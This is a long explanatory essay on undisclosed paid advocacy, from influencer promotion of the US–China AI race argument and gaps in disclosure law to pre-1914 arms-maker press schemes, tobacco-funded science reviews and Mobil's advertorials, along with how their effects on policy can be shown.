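# Undisclosed industry advocacy and the AI race argument

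## What undisclosed advocacy is and how its effects can be shown

In early April 2026 a motherhood influencer in Virginia told her 412,000 Instagram followers that "it's important we invest in American AI". She marked the video as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser, which was Build American AI, the non-profit arm of a political network that opposes much AI regulation.

The reporter Taylor Lorenz uncovered the arrangement for WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, reprints the main passages of the WIRED story in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). The network in the title is Leading the Future, whose main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife.

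Undisclosed advocacy is paid argument on a public question whose audience isn't told who paid for it. The Virginia video counts even though it carried the word "ad", because followers could see that somebody had paid for it but not that the payer had a stake in how governments regulate AI.

Several ordinary activities resemble undisclosed advocacy. In open lobbying, a company's representative argues its case to an official who knows whom the representative works for. In open advertising, the company signs the ad. Plenty of people also sincerely agree with an industry and receive nothing for saying so. All of them may use the same words as a paid influencer, so readers cannot tell these activities apart by wording alone.

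Undisclosed advocacy also takes forms older than the influencer video. A front group appears independent but takes its money or direction from an interest it does not disclose. Native advertising is paid material made to look like a publication's own articles. "Dark money" is a broader term for political spending whose original source is not public, and it overlaps only partly with the other forms. A dark-money group can put its own name on its ads while its donors stay unknown, so viewers may not learn whose interest the ads serve.

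### The race argument

Race framing presents AI policy as a contest between nations, usually the United States and China, that one side must win. Opponents of regulation who use this framing usually argue that China is close behind, that whoever reaches the most capable systems first will gain a lasting advantage, and that safety rules must therefore wait because they slow American companies down.

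The conclusion bears particularly on federal preemption, in which a national rule overrides state AI laws, and on export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad, chiefly advanced AI chips to China.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) collects prominent statements of the AI race argument. Vice President Vance told the 2025 Paris AI summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a critic of the argument, identifies three conditions that its conclusion depends on: a lead gained by skipping rules must last, rules must slow development substantially, and the extra speed must do more for national security than the rules would have.

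Abiri thinks all three premises fail. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This supports the race argument's claim that China is close but undercuts its claim that leads last. A defender could reply that benchmark gaps are the wrong measure, or that even a lead of a few months would matter if it came when AI began to speed up its own development. Against the second premise, Abiri relies on research into environmental regulation, which found small effects on competitiveness and some gains in innovation. It is uncertain whether those findings carry over to AI.

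The dispute is real, and who finances either side doesn't settle it. How fast Chinese laboratories are catching up and how many weeks safety testing takes don't depend on what Andreessen Horowitz spends. The race argument may be sound even if everyone repeating it is paid to do so. But the payer's identity does affect how much weight a listener should give the speaker's word. A listener who checks the premises doesn't need disclosure, but one who thinks "a mother I trust is worried about this" is relying on testimony, and a hidden payment changes how much that testimony should count.

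### What the law makes public

No single American law covers paid persuasion. Separate statutes deal with separate channels, and the Virginia video fell between them.

Election money has the strictest rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors' names to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them. But a donor can itself be an organisation that keeps its own donors secret.

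That organisation is often a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" group that may campaign on policy without naming its donors publicly. Since 2020 such groups have not had to give donors' names to the tax authorities in their annual returns. They must tell the FEC about people who gave towards their election ads, but a video about China and AI that mentions no candidate is not an election ad. Build American AI and Public First Action are both 501(c)(4)s. Public First Action favours AI safety rules, funds its own super PACs and has received money from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats super PACs, dark-money groups and lobbying as parts of one effort. That fairly describes how companies use them, but the disclosure duties for each are quite different.

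The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing the client, the issues, the parts of government contacted and the approximate amount of money involved. The Act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes articles, broadcasts and other material for the general public. A company that pays influencers to reach a senator's voters therefore doesn't have to itemise this, as it would if it paid a lobbyist to meet the senator.

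For commercial promotion, staff guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires an endorser to disclose any connection to the seller that a "significant minority" of consumers would not expect and that would affect how they judge the endorsement. The agency applies this rule to trade associations as well as brands. In November 2023, FTC staff sent warning letters to two trade associations and to twelve dietitians and other health influencers over posts defending the sweetener aspartame or promoting sugary products. Staff objected, among other things, that the posts did not clearly identify the sponsor, the same information that was missing in Virginia. Future violations could cost up to $50,120 each. According to the same guidance, however, the FTC "doesn't have jurisdiction" over political advertising. People could dispute whether a general plea to "invest in American AI" is closer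 to selling a product or arguing a policy.

The FEC has jurisdiction over political ads about elections, but it chose to leave influencers out. Its current rule, in the Federal Register's *Technological Modernization* (2024), requires a disclaimer when a committee pays a website, app or advertising platform to place a message or increase its circulation. A video that a campaign pays Instagram to boost therefore needs a "paid for by" notice, but the same video doesn't need one if the campaign pays an influencer to post it to her followers. The commission reasoned that followers have sought out the influencer's posts and that she decides what to share with them.

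This stems from a 2006 decision in which the commission declined to make bloggers disclose payments from campaigns, partly because the campaigns would report those payments anyway. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) explains that this no longer works because campaigns now pay agencies, which then pay the influencers. The Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to Village Marketing Agency for "digital consulting", and the public filings do not connect any of it to a particular post.

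Two bills in Congress would require disclosure of some paid advocacy. The *PAID Act* (Office of Rep. Takano, 2026) covers payments by a "political committee", and the Senate version, announced in *Schiff Introduces Bill to Improve Transparency of Paid Influencers Promoting Political Campaigns* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), likewise concerns political committees and candidates. Neither bill would have required the Virginia video to name Build American AI unless the FEC decided that the group was a political committee. State law has a similar limit. Austin (2026) reports in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* that California and Texas require influencers to say when a political campaign has paid them, and that California's watchdog needs a court order, which can take months, to compel disclosure.

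Enforcement has been even weaker. The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or adopt a rule, and for 19 months it had too few. On 7 December 2026, more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The Senate was due to vote that evening on two nominees who would restore the quorum. Even with a quorum, the FEC will have no power to make 501(c)(4) groups publish all their donors. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* argues that this is a job for Congress.

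The European Union draws the boundary differently. Its regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as those about elections. Each message must carry the name of its sponsor and of anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor.

### Buying a view and funding people who already hold it

A payment does not show that the speaker is insincere, because a funder can look for people who already hold an opinion and give them money, staff or a larger audience. It can also pay people to voice an opinion they would not otherwise have voiced, and the posts may be identical in both cases.

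Real cases mix the two. Shaka Smith, a Los Angeles influencer in Austin's report, had no candidate for governor of California until a trusted friend, whom Tom Steyer's campaign had paid, suggested Steyer. Smith looked into Steyer, liked his plan to raise taxes on billionaires, and then made two paid ads, both with disclaimers. His support seems genuine, but it began with the campaign's payment to his friend.

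Some influencers use sincerity as the test for whether to disclose. One climate influencer quoted by the Campaign Legal Center says it depends on whether he would have made the post "without any incentive". The FTC rejects that test in its commercial guidance, using the example of a knife enthusiast who reviews knives that manufacturers give him. He may be right that the gifts don't affect his judgment, but he should still disclose them because knowing about them could change how the audience reads the review. The same reasoning applies to policy arguments. Advocacy is undisclosed if the audience can't see the speaker's incentive, even when the speaker is sincere.

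Whether funders bought a view or supported people who already held it matters much more for judging effects. Buying a view adds an advocate who would otherwise have been absent. When the advocates already held the view, the effect to measure is how many more people heard them because of the funding.

Extra advocacy may do harm even if everything said is true. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives a reason to think so, using a computer simulation of a strategy the tobacco industry used. Simulated scientists compare two actions, one that succeeds half the time and a newer one that is slightly better. They share results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Simulated policymakers start out sceptical of the newer action and run no tests of their own. They listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist who passes along only those genuine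 results that make the newer action look worse.

Advocates can mislead a policymaker by sharing only some results, even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose twenty researchers each run ten trials of a treatment that works 60 percent of the time, and everyone agrees that the rate must be either 60 or 40 percent. By chance, about three of the twenty will see the treatment work four times or fewer. A policymaker who starts at even odds, hears only about those three, and treats them as an ordinary sample should end up believing there is about an 8 percent chance, or less, that the rate is 60 percent.

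In the full simulation, across a wide range of settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the falsehood. The effect shrank when each policymaker listened to more scientists. Selectively sharing other people's real findings was often more effective than funding new research and publishing only the favourable part. These results come from a model, not field data, and the model assumes that policymakers take the propagandist's reports at face value. Disclosure could change that, because a person who knows that an interested party chose the evidence can discount it.

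### Five links from payment to policy

To show that undisclosed advocacy changed a law, you have to establish a payment, its concealment, a message, a change in what people believe, and a change in policy. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and the evidence tends to be weaker for the later steps.

Contracts, invoices, official filings or an admission from either party will establish payment. Chorus, a Democratic-aligned programme, offered influencers $8,000 a month in 2025, and reporters obtained its contract terms. Model Republic's November 2026 investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, concludes that more than 80 influencers have "likely" been paid to promote a series of mostly pro-industry articles. One of the posts was disclosed as an ad and mentioned Build American AI. For most of the others, payment is inferred from the pattern of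 posts. That inference may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a contract because like-minded people also share the same links for free.

**Concealment.** Anyone can check whether a post names its sponsor, but it is harder to find out who decided to leave the name out. *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* (Weber, 2026) notes that the Chorus contracts forbade influencers to reveal the relationship, so in that case the funder chose secrecy. Priorities USA, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris, left the decision to its influencers. Steyer's campaign told Smith that a disclaimer was compulsory. Without a contract or a written brief, a missing name could equally be the result of carelessness or a habit that the law permits.

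Scripts and edited drafts are good evidence of how the money changed what people said. So are a speaker's record from before the payment and a comparison with similar people who received nothing. If unfunded commentators moved to the same position at the same time, the funder probably backed people who already agreed or were about to.

An influencer's own impression is weak evidence that a campaign changed people's beliefs. Smith thinks his posts affected his followers, and he may be right, but he has no way to know. Surveys are somewhat better, though people are poor judges of what persuaded them. Weber cites a study of the 2021 German election in which six percent of voters said influencer content helped them decide. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to see a post without its funder's name, the same post with the name, or no post. Comparing the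 unnamed version with no post would show the effect of the message, and comparing the two versions would show the effect of hiding the funder. Estimating the real campaign's effect would also require knowing how many people it reached. A simple before-and-after poll cannot isolate that effect, because an outside event, such as the release of a strong Chinese model, may change opinion in the same month.

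Effects on policy are hard to show because officials may have their own reasons for supporting what the industry wants. A senator who worried about China before any AI company opened a political fund may vote just as the company would like. Even for tobacco, where the industry's plan is documented, Weatherall and colleagues concede that the plan's effect is hard to isolate. Legislators smoked too, and tobacco companies also made large political contributions, so change might have been slow anyway.

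Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study regulatory capture, which Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, defines roughly as regulation consistently directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry. Carpenter treats capture as a matter of degree, which suits most real cases better than a yes or no. According to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, much of the evidence is association or correlation between outcomes and industry interests. Stronger evidence would include bill text that matches a funder's draft, private records of why an official changed position, or a comparison of similar officials or states that did and did not receive the money. If a group without money made the same request and got the same result, the money probably was not decisive.

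Money can also influence policy without persuading the public. A legislator who fears that a super PAC will spend against her may change her vote even if her constituents' opinions stay the same. An opinion poll would not show this influence.

A funder's internal documents are the best evidence of what it intended, but they tend to become public late. The American tobacco companies agreed on their strategy in December 1953, and the papers that let historians reconstruct it came out through lawsuits in the 1990s.

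## Arms manufacturers and the press before 1914

Arms makers' plans sometimes became public within a few years. In 1907 the Berlin firm Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken (DWM) wrote to a contact in Paris about planting a story in the French press, and a Socialist newspaper had printed the letter by 1910. In Britain, H. H. Mulliner, who managed a gun factory in Coventry, described his own lobbying in letters to The Times in 1909, the same year as the naval scare that people later blamed on him. Both cases are unusually well documented, so they are a good test of what such documents can prove about influence.

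### A story for Le Figaro

The machine-gun maker DWM wanted one of the most widely read French newspapers, preferably Le Figaro, to report that France was about to double its order for machine guns. The Karlsruhe newspaper Volksfreund reprinted the firm's letter in *Nationalismus und Geschäft* (1913). According to the New York Times' *Germans In Shame Turn On The Krupps* (1913), DWM wanted its agent to "leave no stone unturned", and its aim was to persuade the German government to buy more of its guns for the army.

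The scheme needed a French newspaper because an official in Berlin who heard from DWM that France was buying machine guns would know that the company had an interest in selling them. If he saw the same claim in Le Figaro, he would read it as foreign news.

Karl Liebknecht, a Socialist member of the German parliament, the Reichstag, turned the matter into a scandal on 18 April 1913. The Reichstag was then considering a bill for the largest expansion of the army since 1871. According to the historian Annelies Laschitza, the bill would raise the army's peacetime strength from 683,000 to more than 800,000 men and cost an extra 1,291 million marks. Liebknecht accused DWM of giving French nationalist newspapers material against Germany. He also accused Krupp, one of Germany's most influential arms companies, of bribing officials to learn about coming contracts and competitors' bids. Two days later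 Vorwärts, the Socialist party's newspaper, printed the DWM letter.

The war minister, Josias von Heeringen, took the bribery charge more seriously than the charge about the press. He conceded that a Krupp employee had bribed sergeants and others, but not, he said, for anything that was technically a military secret. He answered the charge of stirring up conflict by saying that one might as well accuse German firms of provoking the Balkan war. Shouting from the left then drowned him out, according to the New York Times' *Stir Up War Talk To Make Business* (1913).

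Liebknecht said in a speech on 26 April, reported by the Saale-Zeitung (1913), that DWM wrote the letter in 1907 and Vorwärts first published it in 1910. Readers abroad could easily have taken it for a new discovery, although The Spectator did call it "an old letter". The Reichstag's official index supports Liebknecht's account. One entry, Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Deutsche Munitions- und Waffenfabrik*, lists a debate on the same allegation in an earlier session, apparently during discussion of the 1911 army budget. So deputies had already argued about the letter once, without much consequence. It probably caused an outcry in 1913 because it came out alongside the Krupp bribes and a huge request for money.

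The article probably never ran, at least not in Le Figaro. The newspaper denied that anyone had suggested it to them and challenged Liebknecht to name the issue. Le Figaro had an obvious reason to deny it, but the same defence came up in Berlin when Liebknecht renewed his attack in May 1914. According to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index entry on the arms industry, *Rüstungsindustrie, Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken, Panzerplattenfabriken, Schiffsbauunternehmungen usw*, the defence was that the letter went to a Herr von Brandenstein and nobody passed it on to Le Figaro. The entry records what speakers argued and is not a finding. Still, anyone who made this argument was accepting that DWM had sent the letter.

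The Reichstag asked for a commission of inquiry into arms contracts, but a majority refused to let it summon witnesses, arguing that this would require a special law. The government then kept Liebknecht off the commission, and his party withdrew its other nominee in protest. Two trials in 1913 dealt with the Krupp bribes, but no court took up the connection between spreading fear of war and selling weapons, as the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, whom Laschitza quotes, complained. Exposure did little harm to von Gontard, the DWM director who signed the letter. Liebknecht pointed out that von Gontard had since received a seat in the Prussian upper house.

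DWM had something to gain. Liebknecht described a cartel agreement of 1905, extended in 1907, in which DWM and other German, Austrian and Belgian arms makers divided up the world's markets and reserved Germany for the German firms. Deputies on the right laughed at this, apparently seeing nothing wrong with it. Newspapers, including the New York Times in *Reichstag Inquiry Into Arms Scandal* (1913), also reported that DWM's dividend rose from 20 to 32 percent and its share price from 290 to 575 in the year it began its French campaign. But the campaign's article probably never appeared, and if it didn't, something else produced the profits.

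The Berlin newspaper Morgenpost made a much broader accusation, that armour-plate manufacturers were paying for patriotic societies, for retired officials to tour the country preaching war, and for newspaper campaigns against France and England. If true, this would matter far more than one failed article, but the DWM letter is not evidence for it. Of the five links from payment to policy, the letter shows an intended message and a plan to hide its source. It doesn't connect DWM to any change of opinion in Berlin or to the army bill, which came six years later.

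### The naval scare of 1909

Mulliner's warnings, unlike DWM's article, did reach people with the power to act on them, and Britain did build the ships.

British naval policy rested on the two-power standard, which required the Royal Navy to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two naval powers combined. These ships were called dreadnoughts, after HMS Dreadnought, which Britain began building in 1905. Britain was expected to have 18 of them by the spring of 1912, and Germany 13. Then the Admiralty, which ran the navy, learned that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of its published timetable. If German yards also finished them early, Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts and possibly 21. Britain's lead over Germany alone would shrink from five ships to one, or become a deficit of three. Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. Campaigners now successfully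 demanded eight, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

In the popular version, an arms contractor invented the naval scare. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, from the British campaign website Arming All Sides, gives this account. Mulliner's firm, Coventry Ordnance Works, had invested in a plant for making big guns but had no orders for it. From May 1906 he warned the Admiralty that Krupp was secretly expanding, and on 3 March 1909 he made his case to the prime minister at 10 Downing Street. Ten days later the government published naval estimates that were £2,823,200 higher, with provision for four dreadnoughts at once and four more if the fears about Germany proved justified.

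Mulliner's commercial motive is well established. In July 1909 an MP complained in the House of Commons that Coventry had received no orders for heavy gun mountings and that "much valuable plant" was idle. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, replied that the firm had received a trial order for guns, according to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, who opposed the extra ships, voiced suspicion at the time, dismissing the reports about Germany as "contractors' gossip".

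In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the historian Matthew Seligmann used the Admiralty's papers to trace where its information came from. Krupp's growth mattered to the Admiralty because a dreadnought's guns and mountings took longer to make than its hull, so the pace of German shipbuilding depended heavily on Krupp's workshops. But the Admiralty didn't need Mulliner to tell it that Krupp was growing. Rear-Admiral John Jellicoe wrote in 1909 that "we knew in 1905" about the extension of the works.

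Jellicoe's word alone wouldn't be enough, since he was responding to Mulliner's revelations in the press and the paper that supported him is missing from the file. Seligmann's informed guess is that the news came from Captain Allenby, the naval attaché at the Berlin embassy who reported on the German navy, after he toured Krupp's works at Essen in June 1905. An American officer who visited the works soon afterwards found expansion "noticeable in every direction". The evidence is firmer from September 1906, when Allenby's successor, Commander Dumas, began reporting building work he had seen himself.

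Officials also distrusted Mulliner because of what he sold. Captain Henry Jackson noted on Mulliner's 1906 letter, "A confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable." When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, remarked that Mulliner had merely confirmed existing reports. Some of the details about lathes and cranes were new, but the general picture was already known.

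DWM had hoped to avoid this reaction by going through Paris. Mulliner's approaches to the Admiralty were closer to open lobbying than to undisclosed advocacy, because the Admiralty knew who he was and could discount what he said. The public didn't know about these approaches until he began writing to The Times in August 1909. Parliament had approved the last four dreadnoughts on 26 July, so his letters can't have helped to win the vote.

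### Where the alarm came from

A bigger factory showed that Germany could build faster, and the panic of 1909 began with evidence that it was doing so. The American naval attaché in Berlin heard a rumour of extra building in July 1908. In October the Berliner Tageblatt reported that two battleships in the 1909 programme already had builders, and Captain Heath, the new British attaché, confirmed the report.

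On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, signed a statement vouching for the reports and let it be known that they would resign together if the government ignored them. Four days later one of them, Sir Alfred Winsloe, gave a colleague the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter. Mulliner's meeting at Downing Street came six weeks after that. Arming All Sides suggests that he was "probably" behind what ministers had heard earlier, but the papers that Seligmann cites point mainly to the attachés as the source.

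The Admiralty sought independent confirmation from Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a senior manager at Vickers, a larger arms company that competed with Coventry. Like Coventry, Vickers stood to gain from a bigger navy. Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because he had served in the navy.

In late February 1909 Dawson went to Germany. The Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it. From there he saw that the yard had already launched a cruiser he expected to find under construction and had started on the keel of a battleship whose contract wasn't due until 1 April. The previous December, a representative of the German arms firm Erhardt had also warned a British military attaché that Krupp was preparing to equip a fleet in secret. So Seligmann's study greatly reduces Mulliner's part in the scare,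 but not necessarily the arms industry's.

Dawson was right about the battleship. At the end of March Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted to the Reichstag that two shipyards had been promised contracts for the battleship Oldenburg and the battle cruiser Goeben in the autumn of 1908, months ahead of schedule. Tirpitz said he had wanted a better price, that the yards would get no money until the Reichstag voted it, and that he expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. If Schichau had started early, he said, it was to avoid dismissing workers. Dumas later maintained he had given the Admiralty much the same explanation in August 1908.

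British officials wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Neither ship entered service ahead of time. Slade had reckoned that Germany could complete a year's orders of eight or nine battleships in two and a half to three years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship. Hasty design changes, late inspections and late deliveries of armour plate delayed the work. Almost all the armour came from a combine of the Dillingen works and Krupp, the company whose growth had alarmed London, and the combine rarely delivered on time. By the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts by Seligmann's count, or nine according to Arming All Sides. Both counts are below the 13 that Britain had expected before the scare.

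Some historians suspect that the Admiralty exploited the German threat to get a larger budget. Seligmann thinks its leaders were sincere, and he relies partly on documents they didn't write for ministers or the public. One of these, a naval intelligence publication from January 1913, still treated the early contracts as fact, but this proves little because the contracts were real. Winsloe's letter is better evidence because he was privately giving a colleague a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Seligmann's most plausible explanation for the error is that the British had become cautious. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships early, and once they caught him doing it, they stopped believing his assurances about completion dates.

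A Royal Commission on the private manufacture of arms examined Mulliner's case in 1935. That July, Sir Vincent Baddeley, a former senior Admiralty official, recalled that the attaché and Dawson had been the most important sources in 1909. The commission's 1936 report advised against a state monopoly of arms manufacture and recommended tighter government control of private firms. These recommendations concerned how to run the industry and don't settle why the cabinet acted as it did in 1909.

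Mulliner may have made no difference, even though he had a motive, he delivered his message to the prime minister in person, and the government then did what he wanted. Without him, the Admiralty would still have had the attachés' reports, the story in the Berlin press and Dawson's account from the ice, and ministers would have faced the same threat of resignations.

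## Tobacco and oil companies' paid reviews and sponsored articles

Lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release about 40 million pages of internal memos and reports. Nobody has comparable records for DWM or Mulliner's firm. Researchers can sometimes use the tobacco papers to compare a paid author's first draft with the published version and see what changed after the sponsor read it. Oil companies have disclosed much less, but the articles they paid newspapers to run are still publicly available, and experimenters have tested how one of them affects readers.

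### Paying for science

Tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes lung cancer by funding research. After an agreement in December 1953, they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which had a scientific advisory board and gave grants to researchers. The grants helped the companies whatever the researchers found, because companies that were funding studies could say the question was still open.

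By the 1980s the argument had moved on to secondhand smoke. The companies set up a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research. In court filings quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group, the US Justice Department alleged that the center's purpose was to coordinate "efforts to fraudulently mislead the American public". The department was an opponent in the lawsuit, but a note of a meeting of British tobacco companies supports the general picture. According to the note, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in every major region of the world, organised by a national coordinator and American lawyers, "to keep the controversy alive".

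The lawyers mattered because they could pay scientists without going through the advisory board. Federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) devoted whole chapters of her opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* to the Council's "Special Projects", in which the companies' lawyers took part, and to the lawyers' own "Special Accounts". Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reprints her description of how lawyers rewarded friendly witnesses with very large fees and grants from both research bodies, and frequently concealed the witnesses' ties to the tobacco companies. An official could easily have mistaken such a witness for an independent scientist.

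Kessler's ruling came from a lawsuit that the US government filed in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written mainly to fight organised crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers violated the court's order to preserve documents. The court barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million.

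The non-jury trial began in September 2004, and Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006. In a 1,742-page decision, she found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had broken the racketeering law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She ruled for the government on most of its fraud allegations.

Kessler found that between 1953 and 1964 scientists had not yet reached a consensus that smoking causes disease, so the companies could truthfully have said that experts disagreed. Instead, they denied the growing evidence in their public campaign while recognising it in internal documents. Kessler dated the consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, and the companies continued their denials for decades after that. She also found that they "publicly denied what they internally acknowledged" about secondhand smoke, as quoted by the American Nonsmokers'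 Rights Foundation.

Philip Morris said neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, but an appeals court upheld most of it in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The penalties were modest for a finding of this size because an earlier appeal decision had prevented the government from claiming the companies' past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. They also had to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "mild". She required them to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

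The ruling is strong evidence of payment, concealment and a false message. It is weaker evidence of the message's effects, because a scheme to defraud is illegal under American law whether or not it works. The government had to prove that the companies set out to deceive smokers, but not how many smokers believed them or whether any legislature voted differently.

### Reviews of passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, measured how closely authors' conclusions followed their ties to the tobacco industry. A review article summarises other researchers' studies, and doctors and officials often read it instead of the studies. Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. They counted an author as affiliated with the industry if they knew the author had received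 its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

| Authors | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Did not conclude this | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Not known to be affiliated | 10 | 65 | 75 |

Ninety-four percent of the reviews by affiliated authors found no harm, compared with 13 percent of the others. Barnes and Bero expressed the gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2, or 14.5, among affiliated authors and 10 to 65, or about 0.15, among the others. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a ratio of roughly 94.

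Affiliated authors were about seven times as likely as unaffiliated authors to find no harm (94 percent against 13). The odds ratio is much higher, at 94, because odds ratios become very large when nearly everyone in one group does the same thing. It also depends heavily on the two affiliated authors who reached a different conclusion. With three such authors, the ratio would have been about 61, and with only one it would have been 195.

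Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year of publication and whether it was peer reviewed. The odds ratio barely changed, at 88.4 (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is a very strong association.

The money may have changed what the authors wrote, or the companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. Either would produce the same table. Adjusting for quality or topic can't separate these explanations, because the data don't include what each author thought before the industry got in touch. Some authors may also have been misclassified. If some of the ten unaffiliated authors who found no harm had undiscovered ties, the real gap was wider.

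Whichever explanation is right, the affiliated reviews made the science look more divided to any official who counted the reviews on each side. Of all 106 reviews, 37 percent found no harm, but without the affiliated authors only 13 percent did. Similarly, in the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, policymakers go wrong because a propagandist affects which results they hear about. Some of the affiliated sceptics would presumably have written their reviews anyway, so the money can't explain the whole difference.

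### A changed draft

In one case the documents do show a conclusion changing. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) uses 30 documents from the industry's files to trace a review article from commission to publication. Sudden infant death syndrome is the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. Philip Morris executives feared that evidence of harm to babies would create strong emotional pressure for smoke-free homes, workplaces and public places, and the company's Swiss subsidiary looked for "independent" consultants to write about the subject.

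In 1997 Philip Morris commissioned one of these consultants, Frank Sullivan, to review all the possible risk factors with Susan Barlow. Their first draft concluded that smoking during pregnancy and secondhand smoke after birth each independently raised the risk. Company executives sent comments and met Sullivan. The version published in a British medical journal in 2001 emphasised smoking in pregnancy and called the effects of secondhand smoke after birth "less well established".

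To support the new conclusion, the authors added a 1999 study that had found no effect but was probably too small to detect one, and an earlier review by another consultant, Peter Lee, which the industry had also paid for. Nobody else had cited Lee's review, but Sullivan's had at least 19 citations in the medical literature by 2004.

Sullivan may have found some of the executives' points convincing, but the order of events makes it very likely that the sponsor caused the change. The table of 106 reviews could never establish that. One case can't show how often this happened, and researchers who search company files for interference will tend to find the worst examples.

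The published review disclosed that Philip Morris had paid for it, so by a strict definition it wasn't undisclosed advocacy. The funding note could have made readers suspicious, but they did not learn that the company's executives had commented on the draft or that the authors had then changed their conclusion.

### How the doubt reached newspapers

Few people read medical journals, so the companies also needed the press. Kennedy and Bero (1999), in *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking*, examined 272 American articles from 1981 to 1994, 180 from the five newspapers with the highest circulation and 92 from magazines. Two people read every article and judged that 168, or 62 percent, would leave the impression that the research was controversial. That share did not fall as official reports on the harm accumulated.

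The coders judged that 94 percent of the same newspaper articles and 79 percent of the magazine articles still presented passive smoking as dangerous. A typical reader would have learned that secondhand smoke was probably harmful and that scientists were still arguing about it. The second point may have been enough for a company trying to delay a smoking ban.

The doubt came mainly from quotations of tobacco industry representatives, who appeared in more than half of the newspaper articles and usually made vague complaints about research methods. They were open about whom they represented, so this was ordinary public relations, helped by reporters' habit of quoting both sides. The industry's own studies contributed little. Journalists cited 121 different pieces of research, and Kennedy and Bero could trace only 15 to tobacco sponsorship, including three sets of proceedings from symposia that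 the industry had paid for.

Some of the activity was less open. One article in the magazine Consumers' Research attacked the evidence on passive smoking without telling readers that the scientist who wrote it had ties to the tobacco industry. A 1989 document in the files of the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds describes plans by the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, to bring foreign scientists to American conferences and have them talk to reporters and editorial boards during their visits. The institute also planned to find "a columnist or professor of journalism" to write about how badly the press covered science. Kennedy and Bero did not establish how many of these plans the institute carried out.

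Advertising may also have influenced coverage. Among articles in magazines that accepted tobacco ads, 72 percent presented the science as controversial, compared with 31 percent in magazines that refused them. Some editors may have been protecting their income, but magazines that refuse tobacco ads probably differ in other ways, such as by specialising in health. Articles in newspapers that ran tobacco ads were slightly less likely to describe a controversy, but the difference could easily have been chance.

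### Mobil's opinion pieces

Oil companies acted more directly by buying space in news outlets. In 1970 Herbert Schmertz, Mobil Oil's vice president for public affairs, worked with the New York Times to create a paid piece written like an editorial. The Intercept's *Leading News Outlets Are Doing the Fossil Fuel Industry’s Greenwashing* describes it as the first advertorial. Mobil ran advertorials, which Schmertz called "political pamphlets", in the Times every week for decades and extended the programme to dozens of other outlets.

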